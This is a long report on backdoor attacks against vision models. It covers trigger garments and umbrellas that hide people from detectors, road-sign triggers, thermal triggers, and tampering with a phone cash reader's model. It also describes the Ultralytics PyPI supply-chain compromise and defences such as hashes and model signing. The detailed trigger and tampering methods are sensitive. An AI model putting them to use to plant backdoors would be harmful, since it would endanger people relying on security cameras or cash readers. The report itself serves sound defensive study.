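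Position mattered even more. A simple pasted pattern made objects disappear in 96.66% of cases when it was in the same place as in training, but in only 16.15% on average when the researchers tried it at positions all over the picture. Testing the pattern only in its original place would therefore have greatly overstated how well the attack works.

### Road signs filmed from cars and drones

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) challenged the digital results most directly in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They put real trigger objects into outdoor scenes, filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, and ran the videos through several detector designs.

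The project page of Doan and colleagues lists eight kinds of sign, including stop, give way and an 80 km/h limit, that the backdoored detectors were supposed to read as a 110 km/h limit. In another test, the trigger caused cars to be detected as motorcycles. Other videos show six kinds of sign going undetected. None of the listed tests targets a person.

The usual method of planting a backdoor, with patterns pasted in by computer, works on models that assign one label to a whole photograph, but it did not produce effective attacks on these videos. Doan and colleagues also developed their own attack, MORPHING, which uses images of physical triggers during training, and they report that it succeeded on the road. They think the earlier failures came from poor preparation by the attacker and are little evidence that detectors are safe.

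They also released their videos as a test set. This allowed another team to check how different attacks perform on the same real signs.

### A second look at the same signs

Dunnett and colleagues ran that check in *BadDet+*. They planted backdoors in Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detectors FCOS and YOLOv5, and the transformer-based DINO, using a road-sign collection with a small blue square pasted onto the signs. They tested each detector on edited images from that collection, and then on images of real signs with a real blue square from the set that Doan and colleagues had introduced.

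The table gives the share of signs that the detectors missed. The first attack closely resembles the one in *BadDet*, and the attacker alters only the training data. In the last attack, which Dunnett and colleagues designed, the attacker also controls the training.

| Detector | *BadDet* type, edited | *BadDet* type, real signs | MORPHING, edited | MORPHING, real signs | *BadDet+*, edited | *BadDet+*, real signs |
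|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 54.4% | 50.7% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 97.8% | 85.2% |

The strongest attack's success rate was 13 to 34 percentage points lower on real signs than in edited images. It failed on about one sign in 16 in the edited images and on up to two in five real signs, though it was still dangerous on all four detectors.

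Some of these failures to find a sign are probably ordinary errors. FCOS missed about 15% of real signs under the first two attacks and under the attack by Luo and colleagues. Three different attacks would be unlikely to give such similar results unless FCOS misses about that share of real signs whatever is stuck on them. Faster R-CNN missed only 0.5% under the weakest attack, so its ordinary error rate must be very low, and nearly all of the 62% in the last column is due to the backdoor.

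For disappearance, the retest partly supports Doan and colleagues. The *BadDet* type of attack had little or no effect on real signs with FCOS or Faster R-CNN, but with DINO it made 70% of them disappear. A transformer-based detector can therefore learn a backdoor from pasted squares alone and respond to a real square. The retest gives less support to MORPHING, which hid at most 55% of real signs. The original attack hides only signs of a chosen kind, and Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt it to hide any kind, so this result isn't a fair measure of the original.

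The disagreement is sharper for mislabelling. The original *BadDet* attack, planted with digitally pasted squares, put the attacker's label on 80% to 94% of the real signs. It was weaker on FCOS and Faster R-CNN because they also kept the correct label for 81% and 99% of the signs respectively, so a car would have received two labels for one sign. On DINO and YOLOv5, the correct label survived for only about 22% of signs. An attack prepared entirely on a computer was therefore fairly effective on real signs, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim that such preparation fails on detectors in the real world. The disagreement may come from the choice of detectors, or from how each team trained and scored them.

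MORPHING was the only attack in these tests that mislabelled more real signs than edited ones on all four detectors. On FCOS, for example, its success rate rose from 60% on edited signs to 77% on real ones. This fits the idea that images of physical triggers help a backdoor carry over to real signs, although MORPHING still put the attacker's label on fewer real signs than the *BadDet* attack did.

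### Why the T-shirt did better than the square

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot reliably make a detector miss objects. When they raised the share of altered training images, either the attack did not improve much or the detector became noticeably worse at ordinary detection.

The T-shirt experiments seem to contradict this, because altered data alone was enough to hide the wearer from three one-stage detectors. Several differences could explain this. The shirt covers much of the wearer's body, while the blue square covers a small part of a sign. Ma and colleagues used photographs of the real shirt, and they needed to hide only people, whereas Dunnett and colleagues wanted any kind of object with the square on it to vanish. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered, but a large, familiar object that looks the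 same in training and in use is plainly easier for a detector to learn than a small mark.

So Dunnett and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for small patterns, but a buyer shouldn't rely on it for clothing. In both studies, Faster R-CNN mostly resisted altered data but was vulnerable when the attacker controlled the training.

In the same paper, Dunnett and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing triggers at a single size. One disappearance attack from 2023 used a fixed-size trigger. When they scaled the trigger to fit each object in the COCO photographs, the attack removed only 32% to 38% of objects, fewer than they had expected from its published evaluation.

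### A person under an umbrella

Three more recent studies use everyday objects as triggers, partly to avoid the weaknesses of small pasted patterns. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is an arrangement of two things, any person holding any umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only the labels on existing photographs, so a dishonest labelling firm could carry out the attack without altering the pictures or the training.

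The researchers tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine iPhone 13 videos totalling about 17,100 frames, or just under five minutes. In six of the videos, a person held the umbrella steadily overhead. The light ranged from indoor lighting to strong sun, and the distance from 1 to 17 metres. In one video the person turned all the way round. YOLOv3 missed the person in 99.66% of frames on average, and YOLOv8 in 98.80%.

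Averages over frames can mislead, as the T-shirt videos showed, but these results also hold up by the stricter measure of whether a detector ever found the person. YOLOv3 never did in three of the six videos, and YOLOv8 never did in four. In the long-distance video, YOLOv3 found the person in 1.7% of frames and YOLOv8 in 3.6%.

In the other three videos the person moved the umbrella around, and the researchers swapped in a second person or a second umbrella. The average success rate fell to 95.38% for YOLOv3 and 95.94% for YOLOv8, and each detector found the person in at least one frame of every video. The rate was lowest with the second umbrella, at 93.00% for YOLOv3 and 91.90% for YOLOv8.

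A full turn made little difference with the umbrella, presumably because an umbrella looks much the same from every side. A second camera facing the other way would therefore help much less against the umbrella than against the bear T-shirt, which failed from behind.

However, an umbrella is a poor secret trigger because many people carry one in the rain, and the backdoored detector would miss them too. The detector also sometimes reacted to an umbrella in the wrong position. In frames that did not meet the attacker's conditions, YOLOv8 still missed the person 1.62% of the time on average, and 4.47% of the time in one video.

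An acceptance test might also reveal the backdoor. Ordinary test images usually do not contain the trigger, but this attacker chose a common one. About 1.5% of the COCO training images already showed someone under an umbrella in the required way. If the 5,000 validation images were similar, and the researchers did not remove such scenes, around 75 of them would have contained the trigger. YOLOv3's overall score barely changed, with mAP50 falling from 68.86 to 68.62, but a tester who looked separately at people with umbrellas could have found that the detector missed nearly all of them.

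### Overlapping objects and a mug

The trigger in *Phantom* (2026) is also a relation between two objects. When two objects overlap in the picture, such as a pedestrian and a car, the backdoored detector drops or mislabels one of them. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, the clean-up step that keeps one box from each overlapping cluster.

The researchers tested four generations of YOLO, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12. Objects disappeared in 82% to 88% of cases on COCO photographs and in 95% to 97% on photographs from the older PASCAL VOC collection. All the COCO success rates in the supplementary results are multiples of 1/65, so the researchers may have tested as few as 65 cases. With 65 cases, the margin of error would be eight or nine percentage points either way.

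The physical evidence includes outdoor demonstrations with real cars and pedestrians. In one, the detector draws no box around a person whose outline overlaps a car's. In another, it labels the person a pizza. The researchers describe the effect as stable across viewpoints and distances, but they also acknowledge that it is highly sensitive to the trigger's size and location, which seems to limit that claim. Someone walking past a parked car overlaps it by the right amount for only part of the way, so a camera covering the whole street would have other chances to detect them.

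Liu and colleagues chose a mug as the trigger for *DETOUR*. They photographed it from several angles and inserted it into COCO images at different sizes and positions to try to overcome the failures they had measured with fixed patterns. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the finished model and so controls all of its training.

Liu and colleagues reported an average gain over earlier attacks of 36.62% across six kinds of attack under the usual test, and 70.81% when they averaged success over positions across the picture. These gains suggest that they largely solved the problem of position. But an average gain doesn't measure how often a detector would miss a person, and a mug pasted into a photograph lacks the shadows, reflections and motion blur of a mug in someone's hand.

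### Thermal cameras

Security companies often propose infrared as a backup to ordinary cameras. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark and probably wouldn't pick up a cartoon printed on a shirt. But the detector that processes its pictures can also have a backdoor.

Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, planted backdoors in thermal detectors with triggers that depend on temperature. The attack success rate reached 98.21% on existing collections of thermal images and 98.38% on footage they filmed with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. These are best results, so the averages may be lower, and they are not given separately for people and vehicles. Still, they show no sign of the large drop that Dunnett and colleagues saw between edited images and real road signs.

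A thermal camera might well detect the person wearing the bear T-shirt, if nobody has tampered with its detector. If one supplier trained the detectors for both the thermal camera and the ordinary one, an attacker at that company could have altered both. The intruder would then need a trigger for each, and the thermal trigger would have to be noticeably warmer or cooler than its surroundings.

Laser scanners, which many self-driving cars use to measure distance, pose a similar problem. *MOBA*, by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, says that digital triggers often fail on them in the real world because the triggers' design doesn't account for how different materials reflect the laser.

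### Results for people, signs and vehicles

The next table separates digital tests, which use edited images or existing collections, from tests that placed a real trigger in front of a camera.

| Test | Study | Trigger | Detectors | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Dunnett and colleagues | Pasted square | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO | Everyday objects, including people | 97% to 98% disappeared |
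| Digital | Dunnett and colleagues | Pasted square | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5 | Road signs | 93% to 98% disappeared |
| Digital | Liu and colleagues | Mug, inserted into photographs | DETR | Everyday objects | 36.62% gain over earlier attacks |
| Digital | *Phantom* | Two overlapping objects | YOLOv8, v9, v11, v12 | Everyday objects | 82% to 97% disappeared |
| Digital | Yin and colleagues | Temperature | Thermal detectors | Objects in thermal images | Up to 98.21% success |
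| Real camera | Ma and colleagues | T-shirt | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet | People | Missed in 98% to 99% of frames |
| Real camera | *CIS-BA* | Umbrella held overhead | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | People | Missed in 95% to nearly 100% of frames |
| Real camera | *Phantom* | Person overlapping a car | YOLO series | People | Outdoor demonstrations |
| Real camera | Doan and colleagues | Physical object | Several designs | Road signs and cars | Pasted patterns ineffective, MORPHING successful |
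| Real camera | Dunnett and colleagues | Blue square | FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO, YOLOv5 | Road signs | 60% to 85% disappeared |
| Real camera | Yin and colleagues | Temperature | Thermal detectors | Objects at an intersection and in a car park | Up to 98.38% success |

The triggers worked more often in the videos of people than in those of road signs, but the tests differed too much to show that people are easier to hide. The triggers for people were a whole garment and an open umbrella, which fill far more of the picture than a square on a sign. The people were also cooperating with the researchers, and were filmed in only a handful of scenes, mostly close to the camera. A sign filmed from a moving car is a harder test because it looks tiny at first and the car reaches it within a few seconds.

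A small badge on a jacket might lose as much effectiveness in front of a real camera as the blue square did, or more, but the evidence from clothing and umbrellas suggests that a large trigger may lose very little. It would therefore be wrong to apply the road-sign losses to person detectors, for example by taking a third off every published figure.

### Newer detectors

The filmed T-shirt tests on people used older detectors. The umbrella videos also tested YOLOv8, which came out in 2023 and was about as vulnerable as YOLOv3. *Phantom* extends the digital evidence to YOLOv12, from 2025. These results give no sign that newer versions of YOLO are harder to backdoor, which is unsurprising because their designers were trying to improve speed and accuracy.

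Transformer-based detectors can also be backdoored. In the tests on real road signs, DINO was the most vulnerable of the four detectors to disappearance, whether the attacker controlled the training or could only alter the data. *Phantom* is ineffective on DETR because it exploits non-maximum suppression, a step in the older design that DETR avoids by producing a limited set of boxes directly. But the *DETOUR* experiments planted other backdoors in DETR, so a buyer who chose it would still be exposed to other kinds of attack.

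All these detectors have a fixed list of classes, whereas a text-prompted detector looks for whatever its user describes in words, such as "a person climbing a fence". *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, used fluorescent ink to trigger backdoors in object detectors and in vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. It reports that the attack worked on physical signs under real-world conditions, and that the attacker could choose when the ink took effect. This shows that the ability to handle language does not by itself protect a model, but it is only indirect evidence about text-prompted person detectors, because reading a sign is a different task from finding an intruder.

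## A phone app that reads a 20-euro note as 500 forints

In the attacks on person detectors described so far, the attacker acted before or during training. An attacker can also alter the model file after training. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) did this to models from Android apps, including a cash reader for visually impaired people. The user points the phone at a banknote, and the app reads out its currency and value. When a hand-written sign was in the picture, the app with the altered model identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints, worth less than 2 euros.

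### An extra branch in a finished model

Many apps come with their model built in, so they work offline and don't have to send the user's photos to a server. But an attacker who installs the app also gets the model, as Huang and Chen (2022) explain in *Smart App Attack*.

Li and colleagues took the model out of the app, added a tiny second network that detects only the attacker's mark, and put the combined model back. The original model's weights stay the same. Each photo goes to both networks. The app receives the original model's answer, f(x), unless the second network finds the mark, in which case it receives the attacker's answer, t.

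The attacker trains the second network separately, without the developer's data, so checking the developer's training images would not reveal the backdoor. But the developer has an untouched original of the model, which the buyers in the *BadNets* scenario lacked. Comparing the two files would reveal the change at once, and digital signatures on model files rely on the same idea.

### How often the mark worked

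To test the second network on real photographs, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take 12 pictures each. Four were indoor shots, four outdoor shots and four portraits. In each group of four, one picture had no trigger, one had a warning icon on a phone screen, one had a hand-written letter and one had a face mask. The volunteers made the triggers themselves, so the letters varied from person to person.

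The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 93.5%. This is the overall accuracy for the warning icon, the easiest of the three triggers, and it includes ordinary photos on which the backdoor correctly stayed inactive. About half the photos had no trigger, so a backdoor that never worked would have scored about 51%. The attack success rate, which counts only photos with the trigger, is lower. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

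| Trigger | Worked on photos with the trigger | Went off on photos without it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon on a phone screen | 89.3% (75 of 84) | 2.3% (2 of 86) | 93.5% |
| Hand-written letter | 58.1% (50 of 86) | 1.2% (1 of 86) | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% (60 of 82) | 11.6% (10 of 86) | 81.0% |

The hand-written letter is the closest of the three to the sign in the banknote demonstration, and it failed in about two photos out of five. Its success rate was lowest indoors, at 44.8%, compared with 72.4% in portraits. People probably check most of their money indoors. Each group had only 29 photos with the letter, so chance may account for part of the difference.

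Li and colleagues consider the missed triggers acceptable because an attacker can adjust the object's size, angle and lighting. This is reasonable for someone standing in front of a camera, but in the cash-reader case the victim holds the phone and can scan the note again. If two scans were independent, a mark that works 58.1% of the time would produce the wrong answer both times in about 34% of cases. The true figure is probably higher because the second photo would resemble the first.

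The volunteers photographed rooms, streets and faces, not banknotes. The evidence for the cash reader is a pair of screenshots, one of an ordinary note and one with the sign. The screenshots show that the attack can work on such an app, but they give no success rate.

### The cost in accuracy

The second network sometimes reacts to an ordinary photo and replaces a correct answer with the attacker's. Li and colleagues tested five widely used image models on 2,000 ordinary photos, with the warning icon as the trigger, and found that these errors lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The second network also added less than 2 milliseconds per photo, a delay nobody would notice.

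In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the attack with a handwritten letter as the trigger and found much larger losses on the four models they also tested.

| Model | Points lost, Li and colleagues | Points lost, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.3 | not tested |
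| ResNet50 | 0.9 | 36.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.9 | 35.0 |

A loss of 35 points would make an app visibly useless. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger models, ResNet50 and VGG16, are more sensitive to disturbance. This is hard to reconcile with the design of the attack, which leaves the original network's calculations unchanged. To cause such a loss, the second network would have to override more than half of these models' correct answers. The fault may therefore lie in the version of the attack that Wei and colleagues rebuilt. They were also presenting a rival attack, so they had less reason to make this one work well.

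The smaller losses matter more for phones, because MobileNetV2 and NASNet-Mobile were designed for them. The newer test suggests that the backdoor lowers the two models' accuracy by several points. A developer who tested the altered file would probably notice the drop, but a user with no record of the app's earlier accuracy probably would not.

### A measured result on banknotes

Wei and colleagues also report the success rate that the original demonstration lacks. They collected 38,387 Android apps, extracted 89 models and chose 11 whose purpose they could identify, including one that recognises banknotes and their denominations. The table gives that model's results under four attacks.

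| Attack on the banknote model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.33% | not applicable |
| *DeepPayload* | 96.00% | 63.91% |
| *BadNets* type, white square | 99.67% | 99.79% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.50% | 97.18% |
| Wei and colleagues' own attack | 100.00% | 99.80% |

The *DeepPayload* attack succeeded less often on the banknote model than on any of the other ten models, where its success rate ranged from 79% to 92%. It also lowered the banknote model's accuracy by 3.33 percentage points, or about one extra error in every 30 notes. When the second network activates by mistake, the app always gives the attacker's chosen answer, so the owner of the altered cash reader would occasionally hear "500 forints" for no apparent reason and might well become suspicious.

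In the other three attacks, the researchers converted the extracted model back into a trainable form and retrained it on images they had collected themselves. This takes more work but is a greater threat, because the backdoor worked almost every time and the altered model was slightly more accurate on ordinary notes than the original. The altered model also had no extra branch that an inspector could find in its structure.

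However, Wei and colleagues seem to have added their triggers to image files by computer. The road-sign experiments showed how much less effective a trigger can be in front of a real camera than in an edited image, and a phone camera might blur away the faint patterns in the last two rows of the table. The technique behind their own attack is supposed to survive printing and photography, but these results do not show whether it does so on banknotes. A success rate of nearly 100% is therefore best read as an upper limit for a marked note in someone's hand.

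### Which apps resisted

Li and colleagues looked through 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a suitable kind of model. They ran their attack automatically on all 116 and counted it as a success if the app still worked normally with the altered model inside. The attack succeeded by this definition in 54 apps, but the researchers demonstrated a trigger in only a few of them.

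The 54 apps included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, and 21 had more than 100,000 downloads each. The cash reader had somewhat more than 100. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the developers. Their attack failed on several driver-assistance and home-camera apps, but they warn that the same method could hide a trespasser from a smart camera.

Of the 62 failures, 34 happened because the app checked its own packaging when it started and refused to run if the developer's signature was missing. The other 28 had technical causes. The researchers' software could not decode 18 of the models, 8 models did not take colour images, and 2 used an incompatible number format. Li and colleagues expect that an attacker could overcome these technical obstacles with more programming. If so, and if none of those 28 apps also checked its packaging, 82 of the 116 apps would have been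 vulnerable.

The packaging check protects the app as a whole, so it helps only if the attacker has to change the package. Some apps download their model after installation or keep it in storage that other apps can access, and an attacker could replace the model there without changing the package. Li and colleagues mentioned these routes but did not test them on a large scale.

A modified copy on a researcher's computer harms nobody until it reaches someone's phone. The official version in the app store is unchanged, so the victim would have to install the modified copy from somewhere else, or the attacker would need access to the phone or its internet connection. The study did not measure how often that happens, and 54 out of 116 is not the probability that a user's app has a backdoor.

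A clean antivirus report is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Li and colleagues submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of the programs raised an alarm. Most of them look for suspicious code, and the attack had changed only the model. Hua, Wang and colleagues later got the same result in *MalModel*, which hid malicious software in app models.

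Developers can also encrypt the model or run it in a protected part of the phone's hardware, as Li and colleagues recommend. But attackers can sometimes still obtain an encrypted model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, describes a tool that extracted and reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps despite such measures.

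The same review found 27 studies on defences against theft of a model or similar intellectual property, but only three on defences against tampering. The two problems overlap because an attacker usually has to read a model before altering it, but a developer worried about competitors may not think to check whether the file has changed. Checking the model file can also miss attacks. In another attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, researchers left the model unchanged and altered how the app prepared the picture for it. The attack worked on 81.56% of 320 apps.

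### Harm to the person holding the phone

*Robust and Real-Time Bangladeshi Currency Recognition* (Subreena, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who cannot see a banknote often have to ask someone else what it is, which exposes them to fraud and exploitation. A cash reader is meant to make them less dependent on others, but a backdoor would bring the risk back, and users would have less reason to suspect a wrong answer that came from their own phone.

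The app could overstate or understate a note's value. A dishonest shopkeeper might hand over a marked 5-euro note as change, and the app would announce 50 euros. Or the user might spend a valuable note believing it was worth very little, as in the published example. An error between two euro values would be more dangerous than that example, which would be fairly easy to notice because someone shopping in Germany does not expect to hear a value in forints.

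Euro notes differ in size by value, so an experienced user might notice by touch that a supposed 50 was too small. American notes are all the same size, so a person who relied on an app to tell a 1-dollar note from a 20 would have no such warning.

The fraud also requires an altered app on the victim's phone and a marked note in the victim's hand. A stranger who distributed the app widely would rarely meet the people who had installed it. A relative or carer could install the app and hand over the note, but could usually cheat the victim more simply by lying about what a note is worth. The attack therefore seems unlikely to be a common way of stealing cash. Li and colleagues are more concerned about similar apps in future, for example if visually impaired people relied on them to judge traffic.

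### Denominations, counterfeits and cash machines

The altered app misread the value of a note rather than accepting a counterfeit. Its only task was to name the currency and denomination. Most research on phone-based cash readers has the same limited aim, according to *Quantitative Currency Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings through Pattern Analysis* (Ovi, Hossain and Biswas, 2025). Even without tampering, such an app will probably identify a good forgery of a 50-euro note as "50 euros".

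Ovi and colleagues built a system that also checks for damage and counterfeits, each in a separate module. They trained the counterfeit check on different images because the denomination sets contained no labelled counterfeits. That check covers only two Bangladeshi denominations, but a backdoor in the denomination module would not affect it.

Cash machines also have sensors that phones lack. Even the low-cost system in *Counterfeit Detection and Value Recognition of Euro Banknotes* uses a near-infrared camera. The developers tested the system on real and fake notes from Italy's central bank.

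A cash machine would also be harder to attack because it draws in only the note. The mark would have to be on the paper and show up in the images the machine records, whereas with a phone it can lie on the table next to the note. The attacker would also need the machine's model file, which is not in a public app store.

None of these practical obstacles makes the attack impossible for someone with access to the manufacturer's updates. The *DeepPayload* software could handle only models that take colour photographs, but Li and colleagues think it would be easy to adapt. Their result is a reason to protect a banknote machine's files, but they did not try the software on such a machine, so the result is not evidence that anyone has defeated its sensors.

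### Later attacks and newer cash readers

Huang and Chen fooled an Indian cash-reading app without a backdoor. They altered pictures of 500-rupee notes with computed changes meant to be too slight for a person to notice. The app misread 28 of 50 pictures, and in the published example it read a 500-rupee note as 2,000 rupees. They did not alter the app's model, so this is an adversarial attack, like the printed T-shirt patterns. The reported figure does not show whether the changes would still work on a printed note.

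*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Knaup, Holst and Lohweg, 2024) describes an adversarial attack on a method of checking whether banknotes are genuine. The method uses wavelets, a mathematical way of describing detail at different scales. Checking authenticity is closer to what a cash machine does than to what a phone app does when it names denominations, but this attack does not involve a backdoor either.

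No study since *DeepPayload* seems to have put a physical trigger on or beside real banknotes and counted how often a backdoored model misread them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues use *DeepPayload* as their main example of tampering with a model on a phone, five years after its publication.

Cash readers have not changed much in ways that affect these attacks. Ovi and colleagues designed their system for the user's device, and their smallest network has only 287,000 weights. *Nepali Currency Denomination Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) and MobileNetV2* (2026) describes a web prototype that accepts uploaded photos or live webcam pictures and speaks the result. MobileNetV2 is one of the models that Li and colleagues altered in 2021. If a web service keeps its model on a server, an attacker cannot extract it from an app package, but the user has to trust the server and needs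 a connection.

The published attacks are weak evidence of how well the most popular cash readers protect their models. Li and colleagues withheld the names of the apps they altered, and the only cash reader among them had very few users. A larger developer may well check its packaging, as 34 of the apps in that study did, but a visually impaired user has no easy way to find out whether it does.

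## Protecting training data and model files before installation

The attack on the cash reader changed a finished model. An attacker can also tamper with the software that developers use to build models. In December 2024 somebody did this to Ultralytics, a free package for training and running object detectors. These include YOLOv8, which was used in the umbrella tests. The altered package made users' computers mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. It did not contain an image backdoor, but one could have been distributed the same way.

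### How the altered releases reached users

Programmers usually install Python software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection that anyone can upload to. The Ultralytics source code is on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where an automated job builds each release and sends it to PyPI. The package had 61 million downloads by then, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

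PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two altered releases to this automated job. The attacker had tampered with the job's cache, a store of files that it reuses to save time, so the job built the malicious code into the package. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the problem. Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, also said the problem was in the publishing process, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The attacker uploaded the next two releases directly, using a token (a password for programs) that the project had failed to cancel.

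The attacker got in through a flaw that let an outsider's proposed change run commands in the project's automation. William Woodruff, of the security company Trail of Bits, said that such flaws had been public knowledge since at least 2021 and that the project had already had one earlier in 2024. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, quotes him and reproduces PyPI's log for the first two releases. The times for the other two come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*.

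| Release | Went up (UTC) | Came down (UTC) | Time available | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Ran a miner on Linux and Mac |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Ran a miner on Linux and Mac |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Sent out settings and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Ran a miner on Linux |

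Counting the overlap between the last two only once, altered releases were available for nearly 22 hours in total. In the first two, the miner started when a user's program created a YOLO model, according to OSV's public advisory record, *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024).

Release 8.3.45 was on PyPI for 46 minutes before the next release appeared, but it may have done more lasting damage than the miners. It sent the attacker each computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Schulz and colleagues recovered 196 of these messages, all received within 95 seconds, and 94 of them came from GitHub's automated build service. Keys from such a system can let an attacker alter the software it builds and so reach users who have never installed Ultralytics.

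The miners' heavy use of processing power exposed them. Less than three hours after the first altered release, a user of Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's computers, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Other users noticed processors running at 100%, and one reported that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. The maintainers removed the release, but the job also built the miner into the next one, which Jocher triggered.

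### From a miner to a backdoor

The attacker edited ordinary program code, including some in the file that sets up a YOLO detector. Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used a tampered model file. Someone with the same access could have made the package load different weights or train detectors differently. Such a change would have used little or no extra processing power and would not have got anyone's account blocked. Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had only wanted to mine cryptocurrency.

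This weakens one reassurance from the T-shirt experiments. A company that trains its detector in-house keeps outsiders away from the training, but it almost always uses training software that outsiders wrote. Even if the company photographs its own scenes and checks every bounding box, an altered software package could still backdoor the detector.

The company may not know that it has the package. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, did not require Ultralytics, but some of its popular add-ons did. ComfyUI's developers warned that users who installed one of these add-ons might have received an altered release of Ultralytics.

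Attacks of this kind have become more frequent. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) lists six compromises of packages on PyPI, five of them between March and May 2026. In one, the attacker used a leaked long-lived token, which short-lived credentials would have prevented. That precaution would not have helped in two others, where the attacker obtained a valid short-lived credential from the project's real publishing job. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) describes a series of attacks that began with Trivy, a tool for finding weaknesses in software.

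GitHub has since restricted the route through the cache. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, jobs that outsiders can start have had read-only access to the main shared cache since 26 June 2026. Some privately hosted versions of GitHub lack this restriction, according to the same article.

### Whether anyone has done it for real

The Ultralytics attacker stole computing time and access keys, so the case is not an example of an image backdoor in use. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies of seven other countries say in a case study in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) that attackers are already poisoning AI training data. The case study cites earlier joint reporting, apparently *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand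 and the UK. *AI Data Security* describes several poisoning methods and their costs but names no victim. The case study also mentions research in which several organisations had suffered data poisoning, but it does not identify the models or mention image triggers.

Researchers carried out the T-shirt, umbrella, road-sign and cash-reader demonstrations themselves. These demonstrations do not establish that anyone has hidden a trigger in a working security camera or banknote machine, and whether a criminal has ever done so is an open question.

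A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that there are none. After a burglary, an operator might see on the recording that the detector drew no box around the intruder, but detectors also miss people for ordinary reasons, and few operators would think to test whether the intruder's shirt was a trigger. A banknote machine that takes deposits would probably leave better evidence, because it keeps the misread note and the cash inside won't match the recorded total when somebody counts it.

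### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. If an attacker changes one weight in a detector, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A buyer can therefore calculate the hash of the file that arrived and compare it with the one the supplier published.

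Hashes also protect training images. Some large collections are lists of web addresses, and the pictures stay on other people's sites. When a site's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and put up different pictures. NSA reports that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a collection for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. It recommends that the collection's compilers publish a hash of every picture and that users discard any download that doesn't match. This catches pictures that have changed since the compilers listed them, but not pictures or labels that were bad from the start.

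PyPI recommends the same check for software. Developers can fix the exact version of each package they use, together with its hash, so that new releases don't install automatically. A company that had fixed its version at 8.3.40 would have received none of the altered releases, but if it had fixed 8.3.41 on the evening of 4 December, it would have recorded the hash of the release containing the miner and kept installing it.

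An attacker who can replace a file can often also replace a hash published beside it. A digital signature makes this tampering detectable. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker can still replace the file, but cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, which handles models of any format and size. OpenSSF says signing is needed because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that uses it, so the file has to travel between them. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the software, says the chip maker NVIDIA is already adopting the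 standard for its public catalogue of models.

Buyers have to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a person checking a model with Sigstore, one of the signing services the software supports, must state which identity should have signed it. The software also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can make, so the buyer must get the supplier's real certificate separately, for example with the contract.

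A signature would reveal changes made to a file after the supplier signed it, such as a swapped file on a download site or a tampered update on its way to a banknote machine. This works only if somebody checks the signature, and users may not, as the unnoticed checksum mismatch in the *BadNets* study suggests. Signing also does not protect against tampering that happens before the supplier signs.

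### A valid signature on a backdoored detector

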